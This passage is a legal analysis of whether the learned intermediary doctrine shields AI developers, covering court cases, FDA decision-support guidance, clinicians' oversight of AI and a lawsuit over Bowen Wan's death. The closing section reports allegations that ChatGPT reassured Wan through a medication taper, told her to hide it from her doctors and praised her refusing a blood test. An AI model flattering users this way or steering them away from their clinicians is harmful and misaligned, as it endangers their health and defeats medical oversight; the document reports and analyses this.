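In a chapter on drug advertising, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2007) reported that no court had yet followed *Perez* in holding that the doctrine does not apply to products marketed directly to consumers. That same year, however, West Virginia's highest court rejected the doctrine altogether.

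### West Virginia's rejection and the 2016 statute

Nancy Gellner died suddenly in 1999, on the third day after she started taking Propulsid, which her family doctor had prescribed. The doctor had also given her free samples from the manufacturer, Janssen. Her estate sued both. Janssen said that it had adequately warned the doctor and that he should not have prescribed the drug given Gellner's other conditions and medications. The doctor said that Janssen's warnings were inadequate. Janssen asked the court to exclude any argument that it should have warned Gellner herself.

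In *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl* (2007), West Virginia's highest court refused, 3–2, to adopt the learned intermediary doctrine. It gave prescription drug manufacturers the same duty to warn consumers as any other manufacturer. Chief Justice Davis, writing for the court, regarded the traditional reasons for the doctrine as largely outdated. Spending on consumer drug advertising had risen from $12 million in 1989 to $2.38 billion in 2001, and patients could look up drugs online. Davis also questioned how widely states had accepted the doctrine. By the court's count, only 21 states' highest courts had expressly adopted it for prescription drugs, and North Carolina had done so by statute.

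By then courts had recognized so many exceptions that Davis saw no benefit in adopting the rule along with all of them. Davis reasoned that a manufacturer that can warn patients directly when an exception applies should be able to warn them in other cases too. West Virginia also already had rules for dividing responsibility when both the manufacturer and the doctor were at fault. Davis added that manufacturers profit from the drugs and know the dangers, while patients bear the health risks.

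The argument about exceptions is the strongest of these, but it does not require abolishing the doctrine. Hall's *Reimagining the Learned Intermediary Rule for the New Pharmaceutical Marketplace* (2004) suggested that courts ask in each case whether an effective intermediary was present, looking at the quality of the exchange between doctor and patient instead of assuming that every prescription involves a good one. That would be fairer to a manufacturer whose drug reached a patient through a careful doctor, but it would make liability harder to predict. Gellner's own case shows why a doctor's role still matters. On Janssen's account, the danger came from her particular combination of illnesses and drugs, which a prescriber was well placed to notice.

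The West Virginia legislature reversed *Karl* in 2016. Under the statute, a patient who claims failure to warn must prove that the manufacturer unreasonably failed to give adequate warnings to prescribers or other providers in a position to reduce the risk. The legislature based the statute on section 6(d)(1) and left the courts to develop the doctrine. The statute covers only prescription drugs and medical devices, so it did not change the duty of other manufacturers to warn consumers.

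### The reply from Texas and Arizona

The Texas Supreme Court responded to *Perez* in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012). Patricia Hamilton took Remicade, an intravenous drug, for Crohn's disease and developed a lupus-like syndrome. During her first infusion, the clinic had shown her a manufacturer's video that did not mention this side effect. A jury awarded her and her husband about $4.6 million, and an intermediate appeals court upheld most of the award by adopting an advertising exception.

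The Supreme Court reversed. Hamilton saw the video only after her doctor had prescribed Remicade and treatment had begun, so it could not have prompted her to ask for the drug. Her doctors already knew about the syndrome, and she had not shown that a better warning would have changed their decision. The court also reasoned that patients can get a prescription drug only through a doctor, however they hear about it. It left open whether a manufacturer that deliberately misleads patients should lose the doctrine's protection.

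Arizona's Supreme Court took a similar position in *Watts v. Medicis* (2016). Amanda Watts took Solodyn, a prescription acne drug, as a teenager and later developed lupus and hepatitis. The court adopted section 6(d) and declined to create an advertising exception, but it allowed her to continue with claims that Medicis had failed to warn her doctor properly and had violated Arizona's consumer fraud law. A patient misled by an advertisement may therefore have a remedy even where the doctrine applies.

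These courts, like Washington's in *Dearinger*, make the stronger argument about access. They respond less convincingly to O'Hern's narrower point that a company that chooses to tell patients about a drug's benefits should also tell them about its dangers. A court can address that point directly through a consumer fraud claim like Watts's, without treating the doctor as absent.

Canada's Supreme Court kept the doctrine but made it harder for manufacturers to use. In *Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995), a woman's breast implant had ruptured. Dow Corning had not warned surgeons that its implants could rupture during ordinary activity, although it had received dozens of reports of unexplained ruptures. The majority held that a manufacturer can rely on a doctor only if the doctor knows about as much about the risks as the manufacturer does. Dow Corning also could not escape liability by arguing that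 the surgeon would not have passed on a proper warning. Manufacturers in California can still make that argument under *Himes*. The majority in *Hollis* also asked what this particular woman would have done after a proper warning, a test that the California court rejected.

### Which of the four conditions failed

The exceptions look less alike when compared on the four conditions for a sound intermediary.

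| Situation | Control of access | Expertise | Knowledge of the individual | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine at a public clinic | Failed: staff gave it to all comers | Partial: a pharmacist or nurse | Failed: nobody assessed each person | Not decided |
| Birth control pills | Present, but the patient largely chose | Present | Weak: about one visit a year | Present |
| Norplant, advertised to patients | Present: a clinician had to implant it | Present | Present, though perhaps hurried | Present |
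| Chatbot used directly by the public | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Courts have been most willing to require a direct warning when an intermediary was most clearly missing. The Restatement's drafters endorsed the exception for mass vaccination. Only a minority of courts accept the exception for the pill, where the doctor was less involved than usual but still examined the patient and owed her a duty. The advertising exception has the least support, and for Norplant all four conditions were at least formally present. O'Hern's best arguments were about the manufacturer, which could reach patients and had chosen to do so.

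### A chatbot sold directly to the public

A chatbot that people use on their own fails all four conditions. Nobody has to approve an adult's account, and no third person with relevant training has to know that the user is asking about suicide or heart medication. The developer's knowledge is also easier to prove than Wyeth's was in *Reyes*. Wyeth sold vaccine to a state health department, and the court had to infer from common knowledge in the industry what Wyeth knew about county clinics. A company that signs users up itself knows that there is no clinician between it and them. If section 6(d)(2) applied to chatbots, the developer would almost certainly have to warn users directly.

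However, section 6(d)(2) does not apply to chatbots, and an injured user does not need it. Every American case in this section concerned a prescription product, so the question was whether the manufacturer should lose a special protection. Makers of ordinary consumer goods never had that protection. Wisdom called the doctrine "an understandable exception" to the general rule that a seller must warn foreseeable users, and Merrill used over-the-counter drugs as the example of products to which the general rule applies. A chatbot developer starts under the general rule, and a plaintiff who relies too heavily on *Davis* might give the impression that the doctrine would normally protect the developer. In *Hollis*, the Canadian court likewise described the doctrine as suited to technical products that people use only under expert supervision, or to products whose users could not realistically get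 a warning from the manufacturer, and a chatbot on a person's phone fits neither description.

A user can still lose under the general rule. In *Davis* the danger was a recognized disease, and a government committee had reviewed the cases and estimated the risk per dose. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often chatbots cause suicides or delusions, rather than merely talking with people who were already ill. A developer can argue that it could not have warned of a risk that nobody had established. That argument gets weaker as evidence accumulates, since Merrill held that Wyeth's duty arose once experience had revealed the danger, even though nobody had known of it when the vaccine first went on sale. It is also unsettled whether a chatbot is a product, which is one of the issues in the lawsuits against developers.

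The cases are more useful on what a direct warning must do. Merrill refused to treat a risk as negligible just because it was rare, which matters for a service with more than a billion users. *MacDonald* shows that a warning can mention the right danger in words too mild or technical for an ordinary reader. The usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would do badly by that standard. People use a chatbot for months or years, so in that respect it is closer to the pill than to the vaccine. They may remember a notice they accepted at signup no better than a pill user remembers a doctor's explanation from last year's checkup.

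The comparison with chatbots is weakest for the users most at risk. Glynn Davis and Carole MacDonald were healthy adults who could have weighed a warning against the alternatives, and Anita Reyes had parents who could do it for her. Someone who is suicidal or delusional may be unable to weigh a warning, and a child may have no parent watching. These courts required direct warnings so that people could make an informed choice, and they did not have to decide what a manufacturer owes a person whose illness impairs that choice.

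Merrill did allow manufacturers to oblige the purchaser to warn users instead of warning them directly. A developer that supplies its model to a hospital or a wellness company might try to meet its duty that way. In both vaccine cases, though, Wyeth had warned the organization that bought the vaccine, and neither Davis nor Anita's mother received the warning.

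## The view that a clinician who uses AI is the intermediary

An AI system that a hospital's doctors use and the patient never sees is much more like a prescription drug. The software flags a problem or suggests a treatment, and a doctor decides what to do. Etkin and Joralemon call this "AI behind the clinician" and conclude that the learned intermediary doctrine may still shield the developer from failure-to-warn claims. They cite no ruling that applies the doctrine to such software, so their conclusion depends on how well the clinician fits the role of learned intermediary.

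At first sight, a clinician who uses AI seems to fit the role of learned intermediary well. The patient cannot get a prescription treatment without her. She can compare the software's advice with the chart, examine the patient and ignore the advice if it looks wrong. She also owes the patient a duty of care, and using software does not reduce that duty. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026), most legal experts still hold the human professional responsible for the final decision. A doctor who negligently follows a flawed recommendation can face a malpractice suit, just as if she had misread a test.

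A direct warning would also do the patient little good. A hospital patient cannot test the hospital's software or switch it off, and may not know that it exists. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization also rely on clinicians, recommending that they review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them (BMJ Future Health, 2026).

### One alert, from software to prescription

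Suppose a doctor orders Paxlovid through the hospital's records system for a man with COVID-19 who takes verapamil. The software checks the order against his medication list, finds the dangerous combination in its interaction data and warns the doctor. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA (2026) expects such alerts to be based on current drug labeling or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. The software should display its source prominently and link to it.

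The doctor now has something specific to check. She can read the label, ask the patient whether he still takes verapamil, and weigh the risk of low blood pressure against the risk from the infection. She might choose another antiviral, or adjust the verapamil and monitor him. The prescription goes to the pharmacy only if she signs it.

Paxlovid's manufacturer has to warn the doctor about the drug, and the software developer has to warn her about the software, for example by telling her that it cannot see prescriptions from other hospitals. If the learned intermediary doctrine applied to the software, the developer could give that warning to the doctor alone. The law firm Winston & Strawn adds in *A New Intermediary* that AI that recommends treatments may itself become a de facto intermediary between the drug's manufacturer and the patient.

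If the alert appears and the doctor carelessly dismisses it, the patient has a malpractice claim against the doctor and probably no warning claim against the developer. The case is harder if the software wrongly finds no interaction, as ChatGPT did when researchers asked it about these two drugs. The doctor then gets no alert and must remember the danger herself. Etkin and Joralemon write that any prescriber would recognize this interaction. But hospitals install interaction software largely for the combinations that doctors do not remember, and for those a missing alert can be as misleading as a wrong answer.

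### The Cures Act test

Congress wrote a similar view of the clinician into medical device law in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Act excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which frees it from FDA device regulation. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
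2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that advises patients fails the third criterion. The FDA's examples of software that can qualify include drug-interaction alerts for professionals, provided the doctor can see what the alerts are based on.

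The fourth criterion is the closest to the learned intermediary doctrine. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by identifying the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, and any data missing for the individual patient, and by describing in plain language how they built and tested the software. In one of the agency's examples, a program that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies remains a device because the doctor cannot read the full studies or see which of them best match her patient. A sepsis alarm also remains a device, partly because the doctor has too little time to check it.

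The test, however, is whether the developer *intended* to enable independent review, so a product can pass even if busy doctors seldom do the review. The FDA adds only that some developers may need to run usability tests. Exemption is therefore weak evidence that a doctor acted as a real intermediary in a particular case.

The exemption from device regulation could work against the developer in court. Because exempt software is not a device under federal law and requires no prescription, the developer would have to argue by analogy that the learned intermediary doctrine applies. Alternatively, it could use the sophisticated intermediary doctrine and show that it actually and reasonably relied on the hospital's doctors. A court might accept either argument, but neither gives the developer the automatic protection that a drug manufacturer gets.

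### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, but developers use it to decide whether they need the agency's permission to sell a product.

The main change concerns software that gives a doctor one answer. The 2022 version treated such software as a device and expected a list of options. The FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. For instance, a program may now recommend a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the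 FDA can withdraw this leniency whenever it sees fit. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency did not explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

The old rule had an obvious weakness, since a developer might have to pad a list with treatments that no sensible doctor would choose. But a doctor given a list still has to choose from it, while a doctor given a single recommendation only has to approve it. The developer is also now the first to judge whether there is any choice to offer.

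The FDA also relaxed its position on risk scores. In 2022 it said software that calculates a patient's risk of a specific disease failed the third criterion. It now gives examples of risk software it will not regulate, including a program that predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program would still need FDA oversight if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

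Gonzalez and Newberger also read the new guidance as asking for less detail. Developers may summarize their general approach at a level that suits the user, and the FDA warns them against overloading doctors with information. A short summary is better if doctors would ignore a long technical report, but a company that wants to rely on a doctor as the learned intermediary still has to inform her adequately.

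Another federal proposal would reduce the information further. As of January 2026, developers of certified health-record software had to supply detailed information about its predictive tools, including AI, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the federal health IT office (ASTP/ONC) proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of an effort to cut costs for developers and providers.

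Covington observes that the January guidance does not settle how the exemption applies to a chatbot for clinicians. On August 18, 2026, the FDA opened a consultation on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the consultation's discussion paper poses 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper suggests assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). After the paper came out, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

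### Advice that a doctor cannot inspect

A doctor can trace a conventional interaction alert back to a drug label, but she cannot trace the output of many AI systems, whose developers may be unable to explain a particular answer. In *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, Tschider (2025) warns that this matters for compensation. Tschider argues that FDA regulation may do little to prevent injuries from AI devices, and that courts may still reject injured patients' claims because judges trust the FDA's process and the physician's expertise.

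Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, makes a more technical version of the objection. Xu argues that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, fail the Cures Act's requirement of independent review in three ways. A model's explanation of its answer is more generated text, not a record of how it reached the answer. Its citations may be invented or may not support the claim. And it usually presents one confident recommendation without showing the uncertainty behind it. Xu concludes that the developer is often better placed than the doctor to detect such failures, which reverses the doctrine's usual assumption about who has the expertise.

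Xu illustrates the problem with an invented case. An 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kilograms and has reduced kidney function needs apixaban, a blood thinner. The label calls for half the standard dose if a patient meets two of three criteria for age, weight and kidney function, and this patient meets all three. The hospital's language model recommends the full dose and cites a guideline that does not exist. A hurried cardiologist approves the dose, and the patient has a severe hemorrhage.

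This example undermines the clinician's role less than Xu suggests. The cardiologist did not need to understand the model to catch the error, because the dosing criteria are on the drug's label. She lacked time, or a reason to doubt a fluent answer. The objection is stronger when the doctor has nothing comparable to look up, as when a system predicts from hundreds of items in a patient's record that he will deteriorate. She can compare that prediction with her own impression, but if the two differ, she may have no way to tell which is right.

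Defenders of the clinician's role can reply that doctors often prescribe treatments that nobody fully understands. Researchers still debate why electroconvulsive therapy, the treatment in *Himes*, relieves depression. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a doctor needs to know what a treatment does, how often it causes harm and which patients are most at risk, but the doctrine has never required her to know how the treatment works.

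That is a good reply to the objection that opacity alone disqualifies the doctor. It also sets a standard that AI developers have to meet, because doctors rely on drugs whose mechanism is unknown only after trials have measured their effects. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarizes an example from Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, of how AI evidence can fall short. An algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays performed well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A drug has the same chemistry in every hospital, so a doctor can apply trial results from elsewhere with more confidence.

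Price also notes that fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial makeup of their data. Without such information, a doctor cannot judge whether a system's test results apply to her patient. Developers could fill much of this gap by publishing error rates by hospital and patient group. For a fixed model with one narrow task, those figures could work much like a drug label. They would be harder to produce for a language model that answers any question and may word its answer differently each time.

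### Whether clinicians catch the errors

A well-informed doctor can protect a patient from an AI's mistakes only if she notices them. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) argues that policymakers leave too much of this work to individual clinicians, and that a growing body of research shows doctors are poorly prepared for it. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price said that clinicians "often aren't great at catching AI errors" and gave three reasons. Many clinicians lack the time to check. Older doctors did not learn in medical school to look for algorithmic errors. People also tend to defer to a machine that is usually right, which is known as automation bias.

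Better training should help with the second problem, and Michigan's medical school already runs a program on the use of medical AI. Automation bias is harder to remove, because a more accurate system gives doctors more reason to trust it. According to the FDA, this bias can lead a doctor to follow bad advice or to fail to act because the software did not prompt her. Warnings and explanations may not be enough to prevent either error. According to The Regulatory Review, Price cites findings that clinicians often miss flawed or biased models even when they have tools that explain the output.

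Price does not put a figure on "often" in the interview, and the figure matters a great deal. Suppose a system gives bad advice for 20 patients in every 1,000. Two of them get the wrong treatment if doctors catch nine errors in ten, but fourteen do if doctors catch only three in ten. Long experience supports the assumption that doctors exercise judgment over drugs, but the same assumption about doctors who supervise AI has much less support.

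Doctors working alone also overlook interactions, so the software may prevent more injuries than it causes even if doctors miss some of its errors. That would be a reason to use it, and would help the developer if a patient challenged its design. But to rely on the doctor as an intermediary, the developer needs to show that she is an effective check on the software, and an overall reduction in injuries would not show that.

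Price's longer-term proposal would rely less on clinicians to catch AI mistakes. The FDA and medical organizations would test AI systems under the assumption that clinicians provide little oversight, and experts would audit samples of the results after release. One reason is access to care, since a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to confirm every answer is of little use in a town without one. But a developer whose product passed such a test could hardly claim later that it had relied on a doctor to catch mistakes. The argument for the doctrine would be even weaker for AI that renews prescriptions by itself.

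### How lay people judged doctors in 2020

An experiment suggested that malpractice law, which should give doctors a reason to question bad advice, may also encourage them to follow it. In March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked a nationally representative sample of US adults to judge a doctor as jurors might (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). They analyzed answers from 1,356 of the 2,060 people who completed the study, excluding most of the others for failing comprehension checks.

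Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system with the necessary regulatory approvals recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 milligrams. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher score meant they were less inclined to blame the doctor.

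| AI recommendation | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 4.55 |

In both rows, participants rated doctors who followed the AI as more reasonable. The bottom row is more surprising because the doctor who rejected the nonstandard advice gave the standard dose, and participants still rated that decision as slightly less reasonable than following the AI's recommendation to give five times as much. Tobia and colleagues concluded that malpractice law was unlikely to discourage doctors from using such systems and might even encourage them to.

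The participants read a short scenario and heard no expert witnesses, so the result is only a rough guide to what a jury would do. Public opinion of AI may also have changed considerably since 2020. But the result suggests a problem with relying on doctors as an independent check. A doctor who expects more blame for overruling the software than for following it has a reason to defer, even when her own judgment is sound. Legal commentators have similarly said that doctors may risk liability for ignoring AI tools as the tools become standard.

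### When neither the doctor nor the developer pays

A malpractice claim against the doctor, the patient's usual remedy, can fail when an AI error is hard to spot. The patient must prove that a reasonably careful doctor would have acted differently, and loses if most careful doctors would have missed the error. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) makes this point about doctors whose employers tell them a system performs better than they do. It calls the idea that AI is only ever advisory a "legal fiction". If the developer is also protected because a doctor made the final decision, the patient may recover nothing from either.

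Some of the proposed intermediaries do not want the role. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that provider groups were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. Their comments were among the hundreds the agency had received by early November, when it had not yet settled its policy, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Doctors have an interest in shifting liability, but their argument is consistent with drug law, which does not require a doctor to repeat the manufacturer's trials.

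The doctrine could close part of the gap, because it protects only a company that has adequately warned the doctor. A developer that knew which mistakes its system tends to make would have to warn the doctor about them. By analogy with the vaccine cases, a developer whose own tests showed that doctors routinely miss a certain error could not safely rely on them to catch it, and might have to warn the patient. That warning would rarely help, because the patient is even less able than the doctor to spot the error. The patient would have a stronger claim that the developer should have fixed the system or kept it from giving that kind of advice.

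## The view that a patient's own doctor or therapist can stand between

On this view, no new gatekeeper is needed, because many people who ask a chatbot for medical advice at home already have a doctor who knows their history, can recognize a dangerous suggestion and owes them a duty of care. If the patient mentions the chatbot's advice before acting on it, the doctor can correct it. Most people in KFF's March poll who had used AI for physical health advice followed up with a provider.

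Relying on a patient's own doctor or therapist is sensible advice for patients but a weak defense for developers. Etkin and Joralemon argue that the learned intermediary doctrine does not protect the developer when a chatbot advises a patient directly, because no clinician stands between the two. They expect the patient's doctor to face pressure instead. Ordinary malpractice law may come to require doctors to ask patients whether they have taken a chatbot's advice.

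### Why the patient's doctor does not protect the developer

The manufacturer of a prescription drug can send its warnings to doctors because every patient who lawfully takes the drug has a prescriber. A chatbot developer does not know who a user's doctor is, and it tells that doctor nothing about the mistakes its model tends to make. The doctor knows medicine and the patient, and she owes the patient a legal duty, although it is unsettled how far that duty extends to a chatbot's advice. But she has no expertise in the model, did not choose the chatbot, and cannot control the patient's access to it.

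When a chatbot tells people to consult a doctor, the developer is warning them directly, because the message goes only to the person at risk, who then has to find the intermediary. A court would judge that warning by the usual standards, including whether the rest of the conversation undercut it. A commentator quoted by MedCity News (2026) doubted that "not medical advice" disclaimers would hold up if a company's marketing had encouraged patients to treat the answers as diagnostic guidance. She also thought courts were unlikely to blame patients much for trusting a tool that presents itself as authoritative.

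### From medication checks to a question about chatbots

In a malpractice case, the court considers what a reasonably prudent doctor in the same specialty and circumstances would have done. Etkin and Joralemon start from medication reconciliation, a check that doctors already make. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, expects clinicians to find out every substance a patient is taking, including over-the-counter drugs, supplements and herbal remedies. The doctor should therefore learn of any supplement the patient takes, including one recommended by a chatbot.

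Etkin and Joralemon argue that the check does not fully cover advice that has not led the patient to take anything. After talking to a chatbot, a patient may be considering a drug, may have stopped a prescribed one, or may have settled on a diagnosis. They suggest adding a short intake question on whether the patient has used an AI chatbot for advice on medications or symptoms. The doctor would evaluate any such advice independently and record why she accepted or rejected it.

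Suppose the man who takes verapamil sees his doctor for a routine blood pressure check. A chatbot has told him he could safely take Paxlovid with it, and he has a friend's leftover pills at home in case he catches COVID-19. His medication list shows only verapamil, so the ordinary check finds nothing wrong. The doctor might learn of his plan if she asked about chatbots. If she does not ask, and he later takes the pills and collapses, he could sue her, but he would have to prove that a careful doctor would have asked, that he would have answered honestly, and that her advice would have changed his mind.

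The first of those would be the hardest to prove today. Courts judge doctors largely by what other competent doctors do, and Etkin and Joralemon acknowledge that clinicians do not routinely collect this information. Recommendations to collect it are accumulating, at least in mental health. The policy brief *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* tells clinicians to ask about patients' AI use proactively and without judgment, and the survey study *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* also advises practitioners to ask. An expert witness could cite this advice, but it does not yet show that most doctors follow it.

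The argument is weaker for drugs that a patient has already stopped taking, because a doctor who carefully compares the prescriptions on file with what the patient takes should find the discrepancy without mentioning AI. The question about AI is most useful when the patient has a plan but has not yet acted on it.

Patients have always brought in bad information from websites and friends, so a separate question about chatbots may seem unnecessary. Etkin and Joralemon concede that this objection has force, and they do not claim that chatbots are less accurate than good medical websites. They reply that a chatbot tailors its answer to the patient, so the answer looks like personal medical advice, and that it tends to go along with what the user wants, even when the request makes no sense. Patients also tend to resist correction of advice they got by questioning the chatbot themselves. In one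 experiment, lay people could not reliably distinguish inaccurate AI answers from doctors' answers. These are good reasons to ask about chatbots early, before the patient is attached to the advice.

Some patients do act on a chatbot's health advice. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medications because of what it told them. That is about 7% of everyone surveyed. On most working days, a doctor who saw 20 patients like those surveyed would meet at least one who had done this.

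The question takes a few seconds, but dealing with the answer could take much of a short appointment. The commentator in MedCity News also warned that once a patient has disclosed inaccurate AI advice, failing to correct it could become a malpractice issue. Until courts recognize a duty to ask, a doctor worried about lawsuits may be safer not asking, which is an argument for recognizing that duty.

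A duty to ask would still not make the doctor the developer's intermediary, because the doctor would owe that duty to her patient. A patient harmed by both a chatbot's bad advice and a doctor's failure to ask could sue the developer and the doctor. The developer could try to blame the doctor, but someone else's foreseeable failure does not normally relieve a defendant of liability, and a doctor's failure to ask is easy to foresee when few doctors do.

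### How much clinicians find out

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) suggests that doctors hear very little about their patients' use of AI. The association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February. Of those who answered the questions about patients, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI, and only 8% said most of their patients had told them. Yet 30% believed that most of their patients were probably using it.

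The AMA infers substantial unreported use. The gap between 8% and 30% is weak evidence for this because the larger figure is the doctors' guess and may be too high. In KFF's poll, only about a third of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. The 29% figure is stronger evidence. At KFF's rate, a doctor with 1,000 patients would have about 300 who had asked a chatbot about their health, yet 29% of doctors could not recall even one patient mentioning it. The survey does not show how many of those doctors had asked their patients.

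The AMA found that 68% of the doctors would sometimes or definitely want patients to use AI for questions about medications and side effects, more than for any other task on its list. They were warier of second opinions on diagnosis or treatment plans, which 40% would rarely or never want patients to get from AI. A single conversation can easily move from side effects to treatment decisions, as when a user asks whether a drug causes memory problems and then whether to stop taking it.

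Doctors have had a similar problem with herbal remedies and supplements. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Foley and colleagues, which found that patients disclosed their use of such products only about a third of the time, often because clinicians did not ask. That supports the screening proposal, since these patients may disclose their use if asked. But a chatbot, unlike a herbal remedy, may have discussed with the patient whether to tell the doctor.

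Young people who already talk to a doctor do not seem more open about chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), the study behind RAND's figures, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Among those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice, 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician, so at most about one in six had told a physician.

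McBain and colleagues also compared respondents who had discussed their mental health with a physician in the past six months with those who had not. After adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics, the first group had 1.89 times the odds of using a chatbot for mental health advice. Among chatbot users, the two groups had almost the same odds of telling anyone about it (odds ratio 1.01). This second estimate is imprecise because only 54 of the chatbot users had seen a physician about their mental health, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43 to 2.35. Still, the result gives no sign that regular contact with a doctor makes people more likely to disclose their chatbot use.

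Therapists should be better placed than most doctors, because many see a client every week, talk for most of an hour and routinely ask about suicidal thoughts. But *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that users were often already familiar with professional support and often did not tell their therapist or counselor about the chatbot. What a client tells only the chatbot may be what the therapist most needs to know. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, about her suicidal thoughts. The policy brief on AI as a de facto provider says a chatbot can become a rival to the therapist, and suggests exploring what the client gets from it.

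It is less clear how much harm this nondisclosure causes. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review for psychiatrists, describes high use and low disclosure as well documented. It presents the effects on diagnosis, treatment and the therapeutic relationship as a hypothesis for future studies to test, and finds no established causal link between chatbot use and psychiatric deterioration. A plaintiff's expert would therefore have trouble saying how often a screening question prevents an injury. But the low disclosure rates alone undermine a developer's claim that it can rely on clinicians to catch bad advice.

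### The lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death

In a lawsuit filed in October 2026, Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT advised her to keep information from her doctors. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they sued OpenAI in California state court, alleging that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license. No court has tested their allegations.

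Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, had epilepsy and took lamotrigine, which had cut her seizures to a few a month. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*, she began discussing changes to her medication with ChatGPT in May 2025 because she worried about its effect on her work. In November, Amazon told her it would lay her off. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) adds that she was having trouble with her memory and speech and feared this would make it hard to find another job.

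In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about lowering her dose. According to KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that she followed a schedule, created with the chatbot, that took her from her regular dose to nothing in roughly 25 days, and that no doctor had recommended it. It also alleges that ChatGPT advised her to hide the plan from her doctors and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have shown how much of the drug was in her body.

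The *New York Times* reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT. According to Free Press Journal and WPXI, the review found that Wan voiced worries about the taper at least 158 times and that ChatGPT kept reassuring her. When she said that she distrusted her doctors, it suggested that their advice came from risk aversion. It only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them. She died on February 12. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and a postmortem test found a lamotrigine level far below the therapeutic range.

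OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that it involved an older version of ChatGPT and that newer models are better at recognizing when a situation needs urgent attention. Wan had been using GPT-4o, which critics considered too agreeable. OpenAI had already announced the model's retirement and removed it from ChatGPT the day after her death.

Wan's parents will have to prove causation. Sudden death in epilepsy also occurs in people who take their medication, and Wan had still been having seizures on hers. The drug's US label advises tapering over at least two weeks, so OpenAI may argue that 25 days was not too fast in itself. The more serious question would then be whether someone who was still having seizures should have stopped the drug at all. That depends on the patient as much as on the drug, and a neurologist who knew about the plan could have answered it.

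The case also shows a limit on doctors' control of prescription drugs. Patients need a doctor's approval to start lamotrigine, but nobody can make them keep taking it. A chatbot that encourages a patient to stop a drug bypasses the prescriber, which a drug advertisement cannot do.

A screening question might have helped in the eight months between Wan's first conversations about her medication and the taper. By January it would probably have been too late if, as the family alleges, ChatGPT was advising her to conceal the plan. The allegation also weakens any argument that OpenAI could rely on her doctors. A drug company whose sales staff told patients to hide their symptoms could hardly claim that it had left safety to the physician. OpenAI could answer that nobody at the company intended the advice and that ChatGPT sometimes said the opposite. But a few recommendations to see a doctor are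 a poor warning if most of the conversation discourages it.

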